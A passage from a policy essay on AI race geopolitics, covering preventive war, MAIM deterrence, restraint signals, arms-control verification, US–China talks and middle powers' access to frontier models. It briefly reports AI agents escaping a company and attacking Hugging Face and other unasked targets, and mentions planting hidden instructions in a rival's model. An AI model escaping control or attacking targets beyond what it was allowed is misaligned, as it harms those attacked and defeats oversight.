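| 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.415 | Peace |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | War |

The turning point is a p′ of about 0.43. Even a modest decline can lead to war, because the decline is permanent and a generous offer today lasts only a short time.

Greater damage from war changes the result. Suppose p′ is 0.1 and the damage from war, c, is 0.5 instead of 0.1. Fighting now is then worth nothing, while waiting is still worth 0.1, since the declining country can take today's offer and later give in without a fight. Nuclear weapons discourage preventive war by making c very large.

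In AI, the United States and China could both see themselves as the declining country. Chinese leaders might expect American AI to improve itself until China could no longer catch up, while American leaders might expect China to copy their AI and overtake them because it has more factories and electricity.

The model leaves out third countries and sabotage short of war, and it assumes that a war would settle the dispute for good. In the model, the shift in power also happens by itself, whereas a government can slow down an AI project if a rival offers it enough in return. Above all, the model assumes that both countries know their chances of winning. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI capability as they count planes or missiles. Two governments might each expect to win, especially if one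 had secretly broken into the other's networks.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states can use the threat of preventive action to keep each other in check. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being attacked. A state that built superintelligence could use it to dominate its rivals, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore disable the project before it succeeded, and a state that expected this would have little reason to try.

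They both predict that states will behave like this and recommend making the arrangement more stable. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the prediction into three premises. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) He assumes that the United States is ahead and that China is the one threatening sabotage, and gives his own estimate of how likely each premise is to hold:

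| Premise | Estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack | about 60% |
| If both hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying them gives about 25 per cent. These are one researcher's guesses, and the result would be 51 per cent if each were 80 per cent, or 12.5 per cent if each were 50 per cent.

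Sabotage could start with cyberattacks on training runs, or with paying local criminals to cut a data centre's cables. Delaney lists assassinations of researchers and missile strikes as more extreme options, followed by nuclear weapons, and considers each step up much less likely than the one before. A nuclear explosion high above the United States could wreck electronics across the country without hitting a city.

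Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage or attack a rival, because it has little hope of catching up in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, warn that such a country might prefer war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their models.

### What rivals could see

Deterrence requires each state to know roughly what the others are doing. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* gives two examples of how hard this is. The Soviet satellite Sputnik surprised the United States in 1957, and DeepSeek's cheap models did so more recently. The United States detected the first Soviet atomic test much more easily, because an American aircraft collected radioactive dust from it within days, but a successful training run leaves no such trace.

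Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology, and that security at most AI companies is lax enough to let them. Spying may reveal the technology, but its consequences are harder to learn that way. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. So even if Chinese agents stole an accurate description of an American project, China's leaders could still dismiss it.

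A state also has to decide when a project has become dangerous enough to attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose drawing the line at intelligence recursion, meaning AI research that runs without people. But companies are likely to automate research gradually, and a government could let them do so without giving its rival an obvious moment to act.

The opposite problem is that the crucial stage might pass too quickly. *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the proposal against standard conditions for deterrence, such as a clear line and a credible threat. He argues that recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections recursion takes months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier line if necessary.

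They also think a vague threat can work. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But the threat did not stop Volt Typhoon, the Chinese hackers who spent years inside American infrastructure. A vague threat may deter an attack but do little to deter preparations for one, and in AI a rival would need to deter the preparations.

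### Whether sabotage would work

Frontier AI projects are easy to find because, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, their data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be easily built underground. Data centres have already been attacked in war. In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

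Stopping an entire national effort would be much harder. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. According to Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's Horinger site probably has less than 4 per cent of China's AI computing power, so Chinese developers could carry on elsewhere if an attack destroyed it.

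However, spreading the training of one very large model over many sites, or protecting each site, would take time and money. A saboteur might also achieve a lot without destroying anything. Delaney thinks the United States might not trust an American model with military work if China planted hidden instructions in it, or merely claimed to have done so.

The threat of an attack might not deter a country even if the attack would probably succeed. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a country loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it. Even a one in five chance that the attack fails therefore makes racing look better than giving up. The threat works only if the country would lose much more than its project in an attack.

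Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. A state could threaten only projects that use the most dangerous methods, above all recursion, and leave slower ones alone. The rival would then choose between a safer project and a riskier one, rather than having to give up AI altogether. This is a better argument than the original analogy with nuclear deterrence, but it makes it even more important where the state draws the line between methods it threatens and methods it tolerates.

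### Whether sabotage would lead to war

MAIM depends on states staying vulnerable to each other. Its supporters want governments to agree on a set of escalating responses that starts with mild ones, and to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that they alarm rivals. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* recommends building data centres away from cities. Delaney adds that someone who wanted MAIM to work might even keep cybersecurity below the highest level, so that a worried rival could choose hacking over missiles. Weaker security would also leave the model weights more exposed to thieves.

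According to Mazarr, MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by attacking first, whereas MAIM keeps both sides ready to attack first. Because each side is so uncertain about the other's progress, they might end up in what Rehman and colleagues called "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts their proposal. In their view, a country that seeks total dominance is the aggressor, and sabotage is a form of self-defence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation, but they argue that MAIM works only if the important people on both sides already believe in it. A president who had never heard of the escalation ladder might mistake a mild first step for the start of a war.

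Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That history shows that sabotage can damage a programme without starting a war, but may escalate to open attack. Around 2009 and 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Iran replaced them and continued its programme. Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked again, on a much larger scale, the following February.

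Some critics proposed an alternative in 2026. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure so that an attack would achieve little, and to promise restraint as well. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience first, and would neither try to win the race nor slow it down. Both plans call for protection that MAIM's supporters fear a rival would find threatening. The choice between MAIM and resilience depends partly on how suddenly AI could give one side a decisive advantage. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would justify an attack.

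### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended developing AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for a race to build AGI are also reasons to avoid one. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. They might attack it, hoping that a limited strike would lead only to a limited war.

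The United States could avoid this danger in three ways, but each is a problem for the case for racing:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would have no reason to race either.
- It might keep the project secret, which would be very hard at the necessary scale.
- Its rivals might expect to win the race themselves, but then an American victory would be far from certain.

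A state that escaped attack would still have to keep control of its superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman point out that a machine able to defeat the Chinese or Russian army could also defeat the American one. They think only very rapid progress would give a decisive advantage, and that people are most likely to lose control when progress is rapid. Even a controlled superintelligence could give a few Americans enough power to end democracy at home.

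These dangers change the two countries' incentives. In a prisoner's dilemma, as in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's first table of scores, each country does best by racing while the other holds back. Katzke and Futerman think both would prefer that nobody raced, and that each would race only if it expected the other to. They call this a trust dilemma, which is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma because a country needs only good evidence that its rival has stopped.

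The argument depends on superintelligence bringing a decisive advantage, which Katzke and Futerman do not try to show. A reader who thinks that nuclear weapons would still deter a country with superintelligence can reject both the case for racing and the claim that racing is a trap. An American president could also believe in the advantage and still accept the risk of attack, if losing to China seemed worse.

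### How likely a preventive war is

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios using factors that affect the risk of preventive war. Their conclusion was less alarming: they judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also found that a state was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

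Powell's model suggests why. A country that already had AGI might have better weapons and could see what its rival was about to gain, so it would be more likely to win and its expected costs would be lower. A follower would have to attack a stronger opponent to prevent something that might never happen.

The two studies are compatible, because Katzke and Futerman ask what governments would do if they believed in a decisive advantage, and the probability of war also depends on whether they believe in it. The newsletter Import AI summarises RAND's answer as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". Advisers who explain how powerful AI might become could therefore help leaders prepare, but could also give them a reason to attack. Weisiger thinks the military benefits of being first are smaller than people expect, and concludes that preventive war should be unlikely if leaders share this view.

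Mazarr writes that Chinese experts mostly see AI as a gradual competition, in which using it widely matters as much as having the best model. This view could change. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and think a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger, since it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war.

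Some people in Washington are thinking about such an attack. In August 2026, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, by the former White House official Jacob Stokes, recommended a planning exercise on when and how Washington would step in to keep China from building AGI. At an online event a week later, Stokes discussed measures ranging from diplomacy to strikes on data centres, and acknowledged that such strikes could lead to full-scale war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called the idea reckless.

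*美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒, reports that Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, urged China to treat a US strike on Chinese AI data centres as a declaration of war and retaliate against targets in the United States. Neither man speaks for his government, and CNAS recommended an exercise rather than an attack. Still, the exchange suggests that a strike meant to be limited could escalate.

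### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest precedent for a monopoly on AGI is the American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. American leaders expected the Soviet Union to build a bomb eventually, so the United States was, in Powell's terms, the declining side.

Several prominent people wanted to use the advantage while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a truly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Winston Churchill, then out of office, also privately favoured an ultimatum.

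President Harry Truman never ordered an attack on the Soviet Union, partly because the atomic monopoly gave the United States less power than it seemed to. The country had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

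American leaders also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. A government that expects a rival to need years to catch up has little reason to start a war right away. Truman had moral objections as well, and in 1950 called preventive war "the weapon of dictators".

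This case counts against the scenario that RAND found relatively more likely, since a country with a monopoly let it end. So does a later case, in which American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in 1963 and 1964, before its first test, but decided against it. States have been less cautious with weaker opponents. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and neither country had nuclear weapons. If AI followed the same pattern, a smaller country that tried to build superintelligence would be more likely to be attacked than China.

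The precedent is a weaker guide to sabotage. In 1948 the United States would have needed bombers to damage a Soviet laboratory, whereas a government can now attack a data centre over a network and deny it. Superintelligence might also give its owner much more confidence than 50 atomic bombs gave Truman. If leaders believed superintelligence could win a war within hours and with few losses, one of the main reasons for American caution in 1948 would no longer apply. But China could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union did not have in 1948.

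## Promises of restraint and agreed limits between leading powers

A country with a large lead in AI could try to avoid an attack by convincing its rivals that it would never use the lead to destroy them. It could also agree with its rivals to limits that stop any country from getting that far ahead. Both plans face a commitment problem, because the rivals have to trust a country that may soon be too strong to punish.

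### Two obstacles to a believable promise

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might make a promise of restraint believable. By restraint they mean a decision not to "trample" other states, that is, not to threaten their survival, even if American AI would make that easy. The United States could still keep its lead and compete in other ways. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that AI will ever make trampling possible, but a rival might still attack merely because it fears being trampled.

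A promise of restraint made today has to bind a much stronger country later, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. Suppose the United States agreed to forfeit $300 billion if it broke that promise. That is about 1 per cent of its annual output now, but would be only 0.1 per cent if AI made its economy ten times larger. Foreign disapproval would also matter less to a country that no longer needed much from other countries.

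Intentions also change, which is called the type shift problem. In 1994 Russia, under Boris Yeltsin, promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Twenty years later, under Vladimir Putin, Russia seized Crimea. A leader who stays in office may also become more aggressive as domination gets easier.

Even a modest chance of such a change can make a sincere promise useless. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival that trusts the present government still attacks if

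p > c/V

where p is the chance that the government later turns aggressive, c is what a preventive war would cost the rival, and V is the harm it would suffer if trampled. If war would cost it 20 and trampling 100, it attacks once p is above 20 per cent.

### Costly signals

An aggressive government can give private diplomatic assurances as easily as a peaceful one. Political scientists therefore study costly signals, which are actions whose drawbacks might deter an insincere government. Patell and Guest consider four kinds.

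| Signal | When the country pays | Possible American measure |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge, backed by a law that makes the president consult Congress before a first strike |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending heavily on research to make AI models respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Paying for that research year after year |
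| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps the promise | Placing AI chips under another country's control |

Sunk and instalment costs do little to reassure anyone. Suppose an aggressive government values dominance at 100 and has spent 10 on a signal. It ends up with 90 if it uses its advantage and −10 if it holds back, so it gains 100 by using it. The spending doesn't reveal its intentions either, because an aggressive government would spend the money too. It has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid being attacked while it is still vulnerable.

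Tying hands and reducible costs work better because only a government that breaks its word bears the loss. But the loss has to be at least as large as the gain from dominance, which is 100 in this example. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a country's reputation could ever be that large. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an enemy, especially if the United States benefited.

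Stricter laws on the use of force could add to the penalty, if Congress worded them carefully. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not cover a first strike with AI-designed weapons, which could involve no soldiers and end within a day. Patell and Guest also suggest ending the defence secretary's power to keep programmes for such weapons secret from most of Congress. They warn that this could backfire by making rivals think the weapons were on the way.

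Patell and Guest's most practical example of a reducible cost is chips held abroad. American companies could keep using the chips over the internet, so the arrangement could last indefinitely. If the United States trampled another country, the country hosting the chips could seize or destroy them. American forces might try to take them back, but they would have to attack the host at the same time as the main victim. It is unclear how many chips would have to be at risk to outweigh the gains from dominance. Patell and Guest admit that Washington is very unlikely to accept anything like this today.

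### Foreclosure guarantees

A foreclosure guarantee would make trampling impossible, or at least extremely difficult. One example is an "active shield", a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. A missile that disables itself if it enters a particular country's airspace would be simpler, because its computer only has to work out where it is, while an active shield's computer has to work out whether an attack has happened, and either side might try to fool it. Rivals would also need to know that the United States had no large stock of weapons without these restrictions.

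Developers could also train AI to refuse to help violate another state's sovereignty. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer wants its AI to behave. At first this would be only a weak signal of restraint, because people can get around a model's refusals or remove them. A full guarantee would have to cover every later model the AI helped to build. It might also have to cover ordinary research, since a new sensor or material could end up in a weapon.

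The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests a political obstacle as well. Officials who rejected limits in a contract would probably object even more to a model that protected a foreign state by refusing orders.

### Why uncertainty makes reassurance easier

Patell and Guest think the United States would struggle to reassure a rival that was certain the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage. Doing so would require both major policy changes and technical breakthroughs. But real governments don't know whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will gain it, or how the United States would use it.

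Suppose again that the rival attacks if it sees more than a 20 per cent chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and abuse it, and that it puts the chance of abuse, once the advantage is gained, at 60 per cent. If the rival were sure the United States would gain the advantage, American signals would have to lower that 60 per cent to 20 to prevent an attack. Now suppose it sees only a 50 per cent chance that the advantage is possible and, if it is, an 80 per cent chance that the United States gets it. The overall risk is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 24 per cent, and the signals need only lower the 60 per cent to 50.

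A rival that expects to catch up also needs reassurance for only a few years. Both points make it more useful to take modest measures such as pledges, new war powers laws and the appointment of officials known for caution. Patell and Guest think no single measure would be enough, but several together might be. A breakthrough could quickly end the uncertainty, however, by convincing Chinese leaders that an American advantage was both possible and close. Modest signals might then stop working when there was no time to build stronger ones.

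### Proposals for arms control

In an agreement, unlike a one-sided promise, each country gives something up and can stop complying if the other cheats. The most ambitious proposals would halt progress towards superintelligence. In November 2025 researchers at MIRI drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to limit the scale of AI training, ban the most dangerous research and track AI chips.

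Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. He says in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the United States should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing anyway, he would have American developers resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

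Others want governments to prepare for an agreement without yet committing to one. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the American government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI research. It points out that companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that American officials use talks with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

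### What each side could check

Past treaties show how much verification matters. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors were stationed outside a Soviet missile factory to check what left it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing it. Large AI data centres are as conspicuous as missile factories, but what happens inside them is as hard to see as work in a biology laboratory.

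The United Nations science brief *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) concludes that developers cannot yet reliably prove to others how a model works inside. It describes computing power as one of the most promising things to check instead. Inspectors could use the number of chips in a data centre, their speed and the time available to estimate the largest model the centre could have trained.

For example, an H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and might average 40 per cent of that during training. At that rate, about 29,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. Judging by Huawei's site at Horinger, those chips would draw about 60 megawatts, which would be hard to hide.

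But inspectors would also have to know that nobody was training a model elsewhere. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 45 such training runs at once. An agreement would therefore have to begin with a much better count of existing chips. New chips might one day enforce limits themselves, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop.

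Limits on computing power also become less effective as training methods improve. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of recent gains. He also discloses that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. A limit at that level would have allowed most of those models, so negotiators would have to keep lowering it.

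### Talks between the United States and China

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and had accepted a few principles, but they had not agreed to any limit on its capabilities. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

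According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because President Trump dislikes the term AI, while the Chinese announcement says "AI Dialogue". The American name therefore doesn't show that the two sides have agreed to discuss limits on superintelligence. The next exchange was due by November.

The incident channel could still help to prevent a war. If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Beijing might think the US government had ordered the attack. US officials could quickly call to explain what had happened, though Chinese officials might not believe them.

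In November Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side explained how this would work. An officer who thinks for a few seconds before approving a target suggested by software might satisfy the agreement. Each country would also find it very hard to check how the other's officers made their decisions.

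### Amodei on pacing

AI developers made more detailed proposals in the autumn of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. He said that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown that a group of agents could attack targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

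The essay, published in September, proposes three steps. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's, as some bank supervisors do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. The evaluators could check a company's promises much more closely than satellites could. But China and the United States would be reluctant to let each other's evaluators in, because the evaluators could learn how to build better models.

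On 30 November Amodei proposed a law requiring a "waiting period" of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly better model to improve future ones. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version itself, and it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland's group modelled how much the waiting periods would slow progress if companies applied them throughout.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
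|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are median estimates with wide uncertainty. In the same modelling, the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

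Another objection is that Amodei shouldn't be the one setting the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for a slowdown. Amodei's call for legislation and outside evaluators partly addresses this, but Anthropic would still benefit from rules that it could meet more easily than its competitors could.

Amodei and Lifland disagree most about China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and that the United States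 will therefore probably need an agreement with China.

Amodei also wants such an agreement, but with American export controls still in place. China would then have to accept limits while it was behind and short of the chips it needed to catch up. It might demand looser controls in return, as it did when it suspended its restrictions on rare earths in 2025.

### Altman and Brockman on limits

OpenAI's leaders want to limit how capable AI becomes, as well as how fast it improves. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on superintelligence relative to human ability in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they reason that people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding, even if it had perfectly good aims.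 The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer would have to show that its safeguards worked before passing each limit.

Such limits need a common measure. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each word or part of a word in a passage, let p be the probability the model had given to what actually came next. Then

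perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that always gave the right answer a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. If that probability were one in five, its perplexity would be 5, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. A limit would forbid developers from going below a certain perplexity until they had met the safety conditions.

Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on a closely related measure and offered to work on shared ones, but criticised perplexity as the basis for a limit. Perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, and developers could easily game it. It reflects only the first stage of training, before the reinforcement learning in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Two models could therefore have the same perplexity even if one had practised hacking for much longer. Kaplan expects a perplexity limit to push developers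 towards more reinforcement learning.

These problems would be worse between rival governments. A company's evaluators might notice that it had reported the perplexity of an older model and kept a better one secret, but a foreign government would be much less likely to find out. However, Pachocki proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements, which would make some kinds of cheating harder.

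### Whether the leader gains from a treaty

Many people in the leading country would object that it has nothing to gain from a treaty. A limit would restrict the leader first and give its rival time to catch up. If the rival cheated successfully, it could even take the lead.

Patell and Guest answer a similar objection to restraint by arguing that restraint would protect the United States. War with a rival of similar strength would be extremely damaging even if the United States was likely to win. The country might therefore be better off giving up the ability to dominate others if this made war less likely. The same argument supports a treaty that keeps rivals from fearing for their survival.

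The leader also has reason to fear losing control of its own AI. If Lifland is right that making AI safe will take years, a country only four to eight months ahead cannot slow down for that long on its own without losing its lead. A treaty that slowed both countries equally could give it the time it needs and roughly preserve its lead.

This reply is less persuasive to a government that doubts both dangers. RAND's researchers judged preventive war unlikely, and Amodei believes the right choices could make AI's risks very small. A leader who agreed with them would have less reason to accept limits and would want very strong verification first.

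The United States has accepted such limits before. In 1972 it and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict their missile defences, so that each would stay vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, when the Soviet Union no longer existed and American leaders were more worried about missiles from smaller countries.

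## How countries without frontier AI can secure access

A treaty between the United States and China could make war less likely, but other countries would still have to secure their own access to frontier AI. Most of the advice for them concerns middle powers, which have strong industries and capable governments but no frontier developer. Poorer countries can follow much less of it.

### Which future to prepare for

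Nobody knows how quickly AI will improve or how large the frontier premium will be. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment essay with two co-authors, combines these unknowns into four possible worlds. Their names fit the combinations as follows:

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
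| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

Chokepoint World is the most dangerous scenario for countries without a frontier developer. A few American companies have far more chips than their rivals and have learned to stop others from distilling their models, so even China falls steadily behind. The US government can restrict access to the best systems and has good reason to, because they can be used for hacking and war. Winter-Levy suggests that some middle powers should respond by controlling something the United States needs, such as a vital part of the AI supply chain.

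If progress is slow but the premium is large, the best models are still scarce but each stays useful for longer. Diplomacy suits this scenario because an agreement to use a particular model keeps its value.

If the best AI is only slightly more valuable than the alternatives, a country can get good AI from several suppliers and gains more from using it well than from bargaining for the best. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) think middle powers could even lead in adapting AI to their governments and economies. Fast AI progress would force companies and workers to change quickly. Leicht recommends Denmark's approach, in which employers can dismiss workers easily, but the state retrains them and pays them generous temporary benefits.

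Access also depends on what AI is mainly useful for. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that a great power can keep its AI to itself if the main benefits are military. If they are economic, it has to let businesses use the AI, ideally including businesses in allied countries.

A country may face two of these worlds at once. An investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) expects open models to eventually handle 95 per cent of companies' queries. In hacking, the best closed models are still well ahead. The premium might therefore be tiny when a ministry summarises letters but large when it defends its network.

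### Promises of access

Less than two weeks before the American export order of June 2026, Anthropic had extended access to its Mythos model to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. The order cut them all off. A contract with Anthropic could not have prevented this, because a company has to obey its government.

Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want governments to negotiate standing assurances with producer states, including published criteria for restricting a model, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and remedies if something goes wrong. A proposed American programme to promote AI exports to allies, described in Leicht's *Import Imperatives*, could put such terms in writing. These assurances would cost little money and protect well against a hasty withdrawal like the one in June, but less well against a president willing to break them to coerce an ally.

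A supplier can also weaken a service without cutting it off. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* calls this a "soft kill switch". The supplier might slow the model's answers, make them less accurate, or replace the model with an older one, and blame technical problems. An agreement would have to specify how well the model must perform, and the customer would need its own experts to check.

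An agreement on access to AI can lose its value even if every party keeps to it. Around the start of September 2026, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said he wanted Anthropic to find a "second home" in Australia. The Lowy Institute's *Why “Australian AIs only” is harder than it sounds* warns that the country could negotiate perfect access to a frontier model, only for a successor to replace it within six months. Australia would need a right to each new model, just as the owner of an F-35 fighter needs continuing software updates.

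A country can make a promise of access harder to break by hosting data centres. American developers are short of sites and electricity, so a country that provides both can ask for frontier models in return. Leicht thinks Washington would find it hard to break such a deal, because American companies would lose computing power they had already paid for. That depends on how much of their computing power is in the country. A developer with 3 per cent of its chips there could do without them, but one with 30 per cent would probably lobby hard to keep the deal.

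Forethought also suggests that a country use a lot of a supplier's AI and buy shares in the company, so that cutting the country off would be expensive for the supplier. But heavy use could also make a cut-off more harmful to the country. Suppose a country provides 2 per cent of a developer's sales, and half of the country's banks run on the developer's models. Cutting the country off would cost the developer 2 per cent of its revenue but might stop half of the country's payments.

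The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest with this approach. It has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It has also agreed with the United States on a five-gigawatt data-centre campus, and in return accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. At the nearly $40 billion per gigawatt that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the campus would cost almost $200 billion.

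The London think tank Chatham House considers alignment with a superpower the most rational choice for some states, especially those that face serious threats or lack technical skills. It warns that the junior partner has few options if the superpower's priorities change. Caffarra objects to similar bargains for Europe, including proposals to give large American cloud companies energy and permitting incentives.

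### Running models at home

A country can also run models on computers it controls. Woodward and Rogoyski give rough costs for what a state without a frontier developer can realistically buy:

| Investment | Rough cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic data centres that run open or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign government withdrawing a model |
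| Legal control of national data and power to audit AI systems | Modest | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| Open models adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Companies neglecting a small market |
| Independent testing and training of specialists | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use the AI on offer |

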